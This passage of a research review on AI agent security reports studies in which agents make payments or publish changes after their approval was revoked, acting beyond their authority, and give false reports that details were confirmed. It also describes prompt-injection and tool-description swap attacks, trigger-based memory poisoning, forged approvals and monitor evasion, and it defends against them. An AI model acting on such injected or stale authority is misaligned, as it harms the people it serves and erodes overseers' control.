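Llama largely disregarded statements marked untrusted, as the policy required, so its choices changed often. Qwen3-30B's choices rarely changed, but its errors tripled whether the competing statement was marked trusted or untrusted. A competing statement marked untrusted should have done no damage, but on average it did about half as much as one marked trusted.

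Liao and colleagues also removed one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of these comparisons, the model was right with the full prompt, wrong after the removal, and right again when the unauthorised material was removed too. In one task, a customer had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two, switched to four when the researchers removed the authorisation, and returned to two when they also removed the old preference. A correct action therefore doesn't prove that the agent is ignoring unauthorised sources, because the valid evidence may be hiding their influence.

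Stating the policy in the prompt reduced errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of that reduction came from Mistral, whose errors fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's didn't improve.

The audit has important limits. The source was only a label in the text, so the audit doesn't show whether models keep track of where material came from when it actually arrives through email, memory or a search tool. Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the prompts with competing material, so the rates don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use. The five models are also small or fairly old, and none is a leading commercial model. People also found the authority question difficult. When three outside annotators relabelled part of the dataset, their consensus matched the researchers' labels only 78.9% of the time.

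### Authority language, identities and stale approvals

An agent that receives a message from another agent must also judge whether the source is authorised, but with less information. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim, such as that an expense had been approved. The models could request the payment, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each of the 60 tasks had one version in which the claim was true and another in which it was false. The model saw the same text in both, so it couldn't know whether the claim was true.

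The researchers varied what accompanied the claim, but none of the additions authorised the payment. The table shows how often each model requested the protected action when the claim was false.

| What accompanied the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Language that asserted authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A source identity presented as verified | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
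| Stale or out-of-scope provenance | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Similar-looking details with no bearing on authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Authority language made no difference to these figures, but Claude never acted on the claim in any form and Llama nearly always did, so this is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. Llama made roughly half as many requests when the provenance was stale or out of scope, but it still acted on almost half of those claims.

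Nemotron's results are the strangest, because a verified identity stopped it from acting at all, while irrelevant details made it act more often. Its results were much the same for true claims, so the identity made it less likely to act without making it better at spotting false claims. Because it also reacted to irrelevant details, some of its response to the identity may have come from the message's format.

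An earlier experiment in the same paper combined a verified identity with delegated authority to approve the action. This raised the share of false claims that Claude acted on by 33 to 42 percentage points, depending on the setting, and the share of true claims by about as much. Responding to delegated authority is reasonable, but the delegation was not evidence of whether the claim was correct.

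Models were also inconsistent about old approvals. In another test, Zhu and colleagues introduced ten kinds of defect into the proof of authorisation that accompanied a claim. Only reusing a stale proof had a large effect on at least three models, cutting requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron. It cut Llama's requests by only 3.3 points, although Llama had reacted strongly to stale provenance in the first experiment.

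A message's route seemed to matter less than changes to its text. When the final wording stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes met the researchers' threshold for a large difference. Ten comparisons met it when intermediate agents could rewrite the message, but no effect appeared in more than two models.

These experiments are small and use invented tasks, and the set of models varies between them because some models failed the researchers' checks. They are better evidence that a cue can have unexpected effects than of how the models rank.

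### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed tests, but a real attacker can change a message after seeing it fail. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). Guo and colleagues used one of the paper's methods, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, against their own improved model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose during training.

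They also paid 127 people in the United States to attack tasks from IH-Challenge. Each combination of model and task had a bounty, usually $510, shared among the participants who beat it. Participants could refine their attempts as often as they liked.

| Model under attack | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
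| After IH-Challenge training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor that checks answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

Training and the monitor both made a large difference. But a success rate of 0.4% per attempt still left more than one task in nine open to someone who kept trying. The model had trained on these kinds of task, and the participants weren't chosen for expertise in attacking AI systems. But they saw every response, whereas someone who emails a company's agent may never find out what it did, and would learn more slowly.

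Kariyappa and Suh's self-checks were also less effective against an adaptive attacker. For GPT-5.3, the better check cut failures by 86% in the fixed tests but successful adaptive attacks by only 45%, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. When the model checked its input, it had detected the conflict in almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but it broke the rule despite receiving a warning.

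### Do better averages make a dependable boundary?

A model's average score is a good guide to how it handles ordinary conflicts, such as those caused by an outdated preference or a colleague's badly worded wiki page. These aren't designed to defeat the agent, so a model that improves from 84% to 94% on a varied set of conflicts will probably mishandle far fewer of them. The average is a poor guide to how the model handles attacks, because an attacker chooses messages deliberately and needs only one that works.

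Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on planted instructions is impressive, and much better than one might expect from the argument that models can't separate instructions from data. But the test covers a published method with a fixed set of messages, and the same model failed about 7% of the tests in which system and user instructions conflicted. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of trials. The score is a reasonable basis for preferring this model for reading untrusted email, but not for giving it unrestricted payment rights.

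Guo and colleagues at OpenAI don't rely on training alone. They describe the monitor and similar safeguards as components that can make up for the model's weaknesses, and argue that defence in depth helps against some adaptive attackers. Their results support this, since the monitor lowered the human attackers' success rate and slowed the trained attacker's progress.

Another layer of defence adds less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Their monitor was a second copy of the model it was checking, so a message that misled one might well mislead the other. On fixed tests, several added safeguards did little for the improved model, and some made it less robust and less capable. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, tried a monitor that finds the text that guided a tool call and checks whether that text's provider had enough authority. It finds the text using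 the model's attention weights, internal values that show which parts of the prompt the model drew on. In their tests, it caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of authorised ones, which makes it useful as a warning but far too unreliable to be the only barrier.

A check in the tool itself doesn't depend on the model's judgement at all. When Zhu and colleagues gave models false claims with invalid proofs of authorisation, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of them, because it verified each proof before acting. This result was certain from the design, and it covers only invalid proofs. If a policy requires two of three people to sign, an attacker who controls two of them can produce a valid proof of a false claim. The researchers call this number the authority cut:

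κ(x) = min |Q|, over every set of signers Q that may authorise action x

With one required signer, κ is 1. In a test with Llama, false claims were accepted if and only if they had enough compromised signatures.

Tool-side checks also don't cover the tasks on which models do worst. They can stop a payment or a disclosure, where models already resist planted instructions fairly well, but they can't stop false reports like those that models often produced in IH-Benchmark. The purchasing agent's controls might stop it from paying Harlow's supposed new account, but the agent could still tell the manager that the new details had been confirmed, and the manager could then add them to the register.

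## How does trust in a source drift?

Trust drift is a growing gap between how much an agent trusts a source and how much trust the source now merits. The agent may have been right about the source at first. Later the source becomes less reliable, or the agent comes to trust it more without good reason, and nothing makes the agent reconsider.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, describe a similar gap between an agent's permissions and its trustworthiness. Many systems check an agent's permissions only when it logs in, so an agent that is later misled by something it reads keeps them all. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. Shi and colleagues also argue, from the halting problem, that no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions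 on every input. That is a good reason not to rely on a single check at the start, but software can still check each action as it comes up.

### A source that changes after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration from April of that year in which researchers connected an agent to two tool servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and the other was their own, which offered a "fact of the day" tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but on its second launch the server replaced it with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages and include the user's message history. Some programs that connect agents to such servers showed users a tool's description at first but didn't tell them when it changed.

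The agent never had to call the fact tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools. The user had to confirm each outgoing message, but the confirmation box in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, showed the stolen text only if the user scrolled sideways. Invariant Labs also extracted a user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending a WhatsApp message that the agent would read. This was slightly harder, possibly because models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. If that explanation is right, approving the server gave it more influence than a stranger's message, and it kept that influence after its description changed.

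Similar flaws have occurred in products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In five of them, an approval remained in force after a relevant change. OpenClaw would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and Cursor would keep its approval of a tool server after someone had edited the command that started the server. An advisory doesn't by itself show that anyone exploited the flaw.

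OpenAI's Model Spec gives a hypothetical case of the same kind, in which an adversary may have corrupted a wiki page since the user last checked it. The harmful instructions in the example are easy to spot because they include giving administrator access to outside accounts. The model could detect a less obvious change, such as a new account number on a page of payment details, only by comparing the page with the earlier version.

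### A good record built for misuse

A source can also behave well for a long time because its owner plans to exploit the trust it earns. In the best-known recent case, which deceived people rather than AI agents, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years on XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include, and became one of its maintainers. The contributor then added a hidden way to take control of computers, which the engineer Andres Freund discovered in March 2024.

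A reputation score is vulnerable to the same strategy. Harlow Packaging's 40 sound invoices gave it a score of 41/42, or 0.976. Suppose the company abandons the supplier register and lets its purchasing agent pay any invoice from a supplier with a score of at least 0.9. Harlow then starts to send false invoices, and the company discovers each fraud as soon as it has paid. The first three frauds lower the score to 0.953, 0.932 and then 0.911, so the agent still pays the next invoice each time. The fourth lowers it to 41/46, or 0.891, and the agent rejects the fifth false invoice.

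More generally, after s sound invoices and k discovered frauds, the agent keeps paying as long as

(s + 1) / (s + k + 2) ≥ 0.9

A longer honest record therefore pays for more fraud. With 100 sound invoices, Harlow could get 11 false ones paid.

One remedy is to give older outcomes less weight. After each new outcome, the company multiplies the existing totals of good and bad outcomes by a discount factor, then adds the new one. With a factor of 0.9, Harlow's 40 sound invoices count as

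1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁹ ≈ 9.85

and its score is 10.85/11.85, or about 0.916. One fraud reduces the good total to about 8.87 and adds one bad outcome, so the score drops to about 0.83 and the agent stops paying. The table compares several factors.

| Discount factor | Score after 40 sound invoices | Score after one fraud | False invoices paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.976 | 0.953 | 4 |
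| 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.898 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.916 | 0.831 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0, because the agent won't pay sound ones either |

The faster the company discounts old invoices, the lower the highest score an honest supplier can reach. With a factor of 0.9, the score never rises above 11/12, or 0.917, however many sound invoices a supplier sends, so a threshold of 0.92 would exclude every supplier. An honest mistake also lowers the score as much as a fraud if the company records both as bad outcomes. After one such mistake, Harlow would need 16 more sound invoices, approved by a person, to get back above 0.9. A factor of 0.95 looks better here, though with a much longer record Harlow could get two false invoices paid before its score fell below the threshold.

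All of this assumes that the company discovers fraud at once. In practice, it may learn of a redirected payment only when the real supplier asks where its money is. If each fraud surfaces ten payments later, and the company records nothing until then, it pays 14 false invoices without discounting and 11 with a factor of 0.9. The delay adds ten to both totals, so discounting loses most of its relative advantage. If the company instead records each payment as a good outcome until someone complains, it pays 15 false invoices without discounting, because undetected frauds keep improving the score.

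A spending limit caps the loss from fraud, however late the fraud is discovered. The purchasing agent's grant allows £10,000 per invoice and £40,000 in total, so the most it could lose under that grant is £40,000. If fraud is proven, the company should stop paying the supplier until a person has investigated, whatever the supplier's score, rather than treat the fraud as one bad outcome among many.

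### Memory that loses its sources

Agents often save notes for later tasks, and they may not record where the information came from. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the email about Harlow's new account and saves "Harlow has moved to account 12345678". A month later, it finds the note while preparing a payment. The email was an unverified claim, but the note looks like something the agent already knows. The agent now trusts the same account number more, only because the note doesn't include its source.

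The same can happen within a single task, when software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may cut a long conversation, prioritising the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model still has access to. A condition the user set at the start ("only pay accounts in the register") could disappear while a later claim about an account remains.

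In AgentPoison, a 2024 experiment, Chen and colleagues planted a few malicious records in agents' memories or reference databases. They designed the records so that an agent would retrieve them when a later request contained a trigger phrase. The attack usually succeeded on requests with the trigger and had little effect on others, which would make it hard to find through ordinary testing. The forged approvals in AGATE's memory tests worked more simply, by imitating a grant.

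In both experiments, researchers planted the records themselves, so the results show what a poisoned memory can do once it is there but are much weaker evidence of how often an outsider could plant one. Both experiments also tested deliberate attacks, whereas the note about Harlow's account could go wrong through ordinary summarising.

### Trust passed from one agent to another

When an agent relies on a second agent, it also relies on whatever the second agent trusts. The purchasing agent may have received hundreds of correct messages from the deliveries agent. If someone then connects the deliveries agent to a courier's website that strangers can edit, its messages deserve less trust but look the same as before, so the purchasing agent has no reason to trust them less until something goes wrong.

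Small chances of error also add up along a chain. Suppose each agent passes on a correct message 97.6% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final message wrong. The message is then correct about 93% of the time after three agents and about 89% after five. An agent that looks only at the record of the agent before it still sees 97.6%. In practice, errors may not be independent, since agents built on the same model can make the same mistake.

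Zhu and colleagues found that Claude accepted more false claims when they came with a verified identity and delegated authority. This is the closest experimental evidence available, and it shows trust in a sender spreading to what the sender reports. But the study didn't follow a chain of agents over time, so it is still unknown how quickly such trust becomes outdated in a working system.

### Permissions that widen by small steps

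An agent that learns from past approvals can widen its own permissions if it counts its automatic decisions as approvals. Suppose the purchasing agent may make any payment up to £500 larger than the largest one already allowed. The manager approves a payment of £2,300. The agent then allows £2,800 by itself, treats that as a precedent, and allows £3,300. After 16 steps, it allows £10,300 without asking anyone. If only the manager's decisions counted as precedents, it would stop at £2,800.

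This example is invented, and the available studies of learned permissions don't measure whether those permissions widen over time. Hedwig's rule that five approvals make the agent less likely to ask about a file shows how widening could begin. According to Help Net Security, Wu and colleagues found that users were more cautious when an assistant asked for data it didn't need, but about 74% still chose to always share, down from about 83%. About 90% shared unneeded data in at least some scenarios. A series of slightly excessive requests could therefore give an agent much more access than it needs before most users objected.

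Products have also widened permissions in a single step, by saving less detail than the user approved. Twelve of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected describe an action that went beyond its approval even though nothing had changed since the approval. When a user chose to always allow one exact command, OpenClaw saved an approval that also covered the same program with different arguments. Another saved approval was for a command in one folder, but OpenClaw accepted that approval in other folders too. Users could not have found these problems by reviewing only what they had clicked.

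### Explicit grants go stale too

A written grant avoids some of these problems, because neither a good record nor a forged memory should extend it. But it describes what someone wanted when they wrote it. The manager may withdraw permission, the supplier may revise an invoice, or the company may tighten its policy while the agent is working. One OpenClaw advisory concerns a queued action that a user had approved, which still ran after the policy became stricter. Jenkins, a widely used program for building software, had a similar flaw in 2024 that let it rerun an approved script after someone had revoked the approval.

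Revocation is the withdrawal of a grant before it expires. It takes effect only if it reaches the software that carries out the action. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the finance director's approval of invoice 1047 at 10:00, the director revokes the approval at 10:01, and the payment request reaches the bank at 10:02. The invoice, amount and account are unchanged, so a bank that checks only those details will pay.

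Some common frameworks for building agents don't fully check for changes between a call's approval and its execution. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands software kit execute an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the outside world. OpenAI's equivalent kit looks up a decision tied to the call's exact arguments, which protects against altered arguments but not all other changes.

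### Checking authority when the action takes effect

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, first published in July 2026. The "commit" is the moment at which an action becomes lasting, such as when the bank records a payment. The service that performs the action must confirm at that moment that at least one complete justification still holds. For invoice 1047, a justification could consist of the following:

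- a live grant, such as the finance director's approval
- current premises, the facts on which the approval depended, such as the amount on the invoice
- completed dependencies, such as confirmation that the goods have arrived
- a binding that matches this exact payment, including the payee and the amount
- an eligible path, meaning that nobody has cancelled the task from which the payment came

If C is the set of justifications presented and x is the current state together with the exact action, the rule is

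CTA(x, C) holds if and only if some J in C satisfies Valid(x, J)

Valid(x, J) requires every part of J to be genuine, current and issued for the same justification. The last requirement prevents a program from combining parts of different approvals. Suppose the finance director approves invoice 1047 for £2,300. Harlow revises it to £3,100, and a deputy approves the revised version but then withdraws that approval. The director's approval is still in force. A program that checks each part separately will find an approval in force (the director's) and a current amount (the one the deputy approved), and pay £3,100 although no approval in force covers that sum. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this kind of mixing only in constructed cases.

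One justification is enough. If the deputy withdraws approval but the director has separately approved the revised invoice, the payment can still go ahead.

The check and the action must also be one indivisible step, because otherwise the approval might no longer be valid when the agent acts. That is fairly simple if one service holds both the approval and the record the agent wants to change. It is harder for a payment, since the company holds the approval and the bank holds the money. The approval service can then issue a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action, which the other service accepts once. But if the reservation lasts for time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the action may take effect up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation, even if someone has revoked the approval in the meantime.

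A shorter reservation limits this stale authority but may expire before the agent can use it. In tests with 16 programs working at once on separate records, about 96% of actions finished within a tenth of a second, and more than 99% within three tenths. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded. Longer reservations didn't help the other 15, because the successful change updated the record and their reservations were for the old version.

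### What agents did when their authority changed

Santos-Grueiro tested how five models respond to a change in authority, using 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to simulated services. The prompt told each model that it could make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. In some runs the model got no signal, in others it got a factual notice, and in the rest it had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how often the model completed the task by making an unauthorised change when no protective check was in place.

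| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

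In many of the runs without a signal, the model could not have known that it no longer had approval. But the models could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools, and GPT still completed eight of those 14 tasks without authority, Sonnet nine and Gemma 13. Notices made a large difference. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive.

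The status tool helped only models that used it. After the change, GPT checked in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. An agent can therefore fail to check a rule even when it knows the rule and has the means to check it.

Ordinary measures of success can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from τ-bench, an established test of agents, and added an approval that disappeared just before the agent's first change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the unauthorised change in every run, and the test's official scoring gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

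In another experiment, agents fixed bugs in real code and then published the result. After the agent had read its permission to publish to the live version, that permission disappeared. Without a check on the grant, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs, and their code always passed its tests. With commit-time authorisation, no agent published to the live version in any of the 12 runs. A refusal needn't end the task if the grant includes a safe alternative. In 11 runs, the agent then published to a test version for which it had separate permission, as its instructions recommended, and in the other it stopped.

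Sometimes the model has no chance to detect that the facts have changed. In LangChain, a model requests a change, a person approves it, and the framework carries it out without calling the model again. When the facts changed in the meantime, LangChain applied all 28 unauthorised changes in the test. It applied none in matching runs with the check added.

An agent can also make an approval it was given out of date by its own actions, without an attack or anyone changing their mind. In one LangChain task, all five models grouped together two changes to a record, both approved for the same version. The first change created a new version, so the approval for the second was out of date by the time LangChain made that change.

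The zeros for protected runs follow from the design, so we learn more about models from the results for unprotected agents. The service tasks are invented, each ran once per condition, and 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so none of the figures is an estimate of how often grants go stale in ordinary use.

### Expiry, pinned versions and renewed checks

Expiry is the only one of the usual remedies that works when nobody notices a change. OpenAI requires every agreed scope of autonomy to have a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. A company could similarly refuse to pay any account in its supplier register that nobody has confirmed within the past year. If a supplier's details go out of date at a random moment, a yearly check leaves the old entry in use for six months on average, and a quarterly check for about six weeks. Expiry limits how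 long drift can last, but a single payment to a thief before then can do the harm, so high-value sources need an additional safeguard.

Pinning a version means approving particular content, usually by recording a digital fingerprint of it, and refusing anything that doesn't match. If the agent's software had pinned the fact tool's description, it would have rejected the new one. Pinning suits files, scripts and descriptions, because any change to them changes the fingerprint. It doesn't work for people or for the behaviour of a remote service, and it blocks useful updates until someone approves them. Pinning works only if the software compares the fingerprint with what it loads. Claude Code once let users pin a plugin to an exact version, but could instead load the latest version from a branch with the same name.

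Repeating checks after a change is more selective, and is probably the best remedy where software can detect the change. But it is difficult to decide which changes matter. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval applied to a whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read blocked a legitimate action. For a payment, the company could require a new approval if the payee, account or amount changes, but not if someone corrects a typing error in the notes. Too many requests for approval could also lead people to grant them out of habit.

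Shi and colleagues would go further and reassess trust before every action. They propose dividing a measure of trust by the risk of the action:

(T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ

T_B is trust in the agent's information, T_I is trust in its intention, R is the risk, and θ is a safety margin. If the ratio is high, the agent proceeds; if middling, the system asks a person; if low, the system refuses. A doubtful email could then limit the agent's freedom to make payments without stopping it from writing a summary. But this depends on sound numbers for trust, and in the Harlow calculation a number that looks reasonable can stay high through four frauds.

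The agent's software should save each claim in memory with its source, date and integrity label. The note about Harlow would then read "unverified claim in an email of 3 October", and the check on the payment would reject the account number, as it would have on the day the email arrived. If a summary combines several sources, it should link to each original so that the agent can look up a particular fact without treating the whole summary as untrusted. Approvals should be stored separately, where the agent can read but not write them, because a note that records an approval is easy to forge. With these measures, the agent can find out who made a claim and whether it has since been checked or withdrawn, though a saved claim may still be false.

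## What does it cost to verify each approach?

A company that lets an agent act on outside sources has to check that its method for deciding which sources to trust is right, check that each action follows it, and repeat this work when something changes. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay only accounts in the supplier register. The company has to confirm that it wants this rule and that the software applies it, but each payment then needs only a lookup. If the agent instead judges from context whether an email about a new account is genuine, nobody has to write a rule, but the company also has no rule to inspect. It can only test the agent's judgement on many emails, and test it again whenever the model changes.

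### Writing and maintaining policies

Shi and colleagues, who designed Progent, consider it impractical to write a policy by hand for every step of every task a user might set, so a model writes most of Progent's rules. Only 6% of the model's later updates to those rules widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. A company can also write generic policies that apply to every task, and no model-written rule can permit what they forbid. Writing these policies is probably the best use of people's time, because a rule such as "pay only accounts in the register" is short, rarely changes and prevents the most expensive mistakes.

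Short rules can still be wrong. Progent includes a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone. A type checker can catch a badly formed rule but not one that names the wrong approver.

Grouping tools by what they do reduces the number of rules needed, because a single rule about spending money can cover every tool that can spend it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that sorts tools this way on 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. Under a simulated rule that banned one category at a time, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses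 to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels between runs. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. A company that used it would have to check the labels by hand, and check them again whenever a provider changed a tool.

### Tasks lost to the checks

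A strict check also stops some legitimate work. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed in Costa and colleagues' tests when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the policy check | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides without the policy check | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
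| Fides with the policy check | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise the 12.5-percentage-point difference between the last two rows in banking. But a company that replaced an ordinary, unprotected agent with the full system would lose 46.3 points there, because the model also does worse when it has to work with text it can't see.

Most of the full system's failures were intended, as when it refused to make a payment because the instructions came from a file. Others were mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, which needlessly lowered the conversation's label. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with a weaker model. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks, but the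 system would still block forbidden steps.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29.97% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, while *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports 59.79%, ranging from 25% to 75% across groups of tasks. An unprotected agent also fails some tasks, so not all of these failures are due to CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a more direct comparison of CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against an agent built on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer of its users' tasks.

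Checks that look for copied text have a similar drawback. AGATE blocked at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how it matches content. An agent that processes files has to copy text from them, so these checks will sometimes block what the user asked for.

### Delay and tokens

Looking up an account number takes almost no time. Most of the delay comes from extra calls to a model, so designs that make few of them are much faster. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that approves a tool call without consulting a model if it fits a plan made in advance, and sends only the exceptions for review. CaMeL has a model write code, often in several attempts. Tool-Guard and DRIFT, two other defences, also rely on extra model calls. The table compares running times on AgentDojo, using figures from *ToolFence*, *Think Twice Before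 You Act* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026).

| System | Running time compared with no defence | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.2 times | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| ToolFence | 1.63 times | *ToolFence* |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 times | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| DRIFT | 7.3 times | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| CaMeL, with Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4 times | *AttriGuard* |
| CaMeL, with Qwen3-max | 12.95 times | *ToolFence* |
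| CaMeL, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4 times | *AttriGuard* |

These figures come from different models and test conditions, and from researchers who were comparing CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT with their own systems. But the gap between Progent and CaMeL is too large for these factors to explain fully.

CaMeL's token use varies even more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median task with GPT-4o. The *AttriGuard* figures for Gemini come to about 11 times the input and 28 times the output, but they are averages over runs under attack, so some very long runs may explain part of the difference. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, output grows by a much larger factor than input, because the planner must write long plans that cover many possible screen states. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026),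 17 such tasks, with up to five attempts each, cost $5.40 in total.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a newer design that lets fixed rules decide most cases and consults a model on the rest. The design used 17.7% more tokens than an unprotected agent in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack. This overhead hardly matters for month-end payments, and even CaMeL's 82 seconds per task in the *ToolFence* tests would be acceptable if nobody was waiting. The tasks an agent fails to complete cost more, because a person has to do them.

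### What does a formal proof cover?

A proof can replace many tests, but only for the property it states. Costa and colleagues prove that their basic method of tracking labels can enforce explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible contents of the tools' storage that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

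if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

where =ₗ means "looks the same to the outsider". In other words, the calls change what the outsider can see in the same way whatever the secrets are, so none of the calls copies a secret into public view.

The proof treats the model as a fixed function from input to output and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it still applies if the company switches to another model. It does depend on the labels being correct, and it doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from the choice of calls, their timing or the length of network messages.

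Progent guarantees that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can still make a policy too broad.

*Kairos* makes the same distinction. It claims to guarantee that the agent stays confined, but reports only a measured success rate for whether each authorisation is correct. That seems the right way to describe all of these systems. Proofs also depend on every part of the design being in place. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a test in which CaMeL, running without its policy checks, was asked to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's author could choose which tool ran, even though the planner had finished the program before any model read the file.

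### How many trials does inferred trust need?

An agent that infers trust has no separate rule about which anyone could prove something, so the evidence has to come from trials. Suppose it fails with the same unknown probability p in each independent trial. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a particular value of p would make a clean record less than 5% likely, a tester who sees a clean record can reject that value with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

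p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions go wrong needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials.

Published tests are much smaller. Santos-Grueiro's 400 coding runs without an unauthorised action would by themselves show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.75%. His system also has a software check, but for a model that judges each source itself, a test like this would be the only evidence that it avoids unauthorised actions.

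Running 30,000 trials would take more human time than computer time. An unprotected agent took 6.3 seconds per task in the *ToolFence* tests, so the whole set would take about 53 hours even if the tasks ran one after another. A person who spent one minute judging each result would need 500 hours, and somebody would first have to write the cases. The cases also have to be independent, because running the same forged email a thousand times reveals little about how the model handles other emails.

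The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the trials, but an attacker looks for cases the testers missed. If a model failed on average once in 10,000 independent attempts, even an unskilled attacker who sent it 10,000 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the paid attack tests described earlier, people who could see the model's responses and adjust their messages needed far fewer attempts.

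The trials have to be repeated when the company updates its model, because the old ones tested a model it no longer uses. Monitoring for unusual behaviour has to start again too. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning anomaly-detection rules. Until then, the guidance relies on software that blocks any tool call no rule permits. If a new model works differently, the company may need another month of data. The register lookup would work as before, though the company should still retest how many tasks the agent completes and any policies a model writes for it.

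### When most alarms are false

Some companies add a detector that flags suspicious actions for review. Suppose one action in 1,000 is hostile, and the detector catches 90% of hostile actions but also flags 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are hostile and it catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate actions. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

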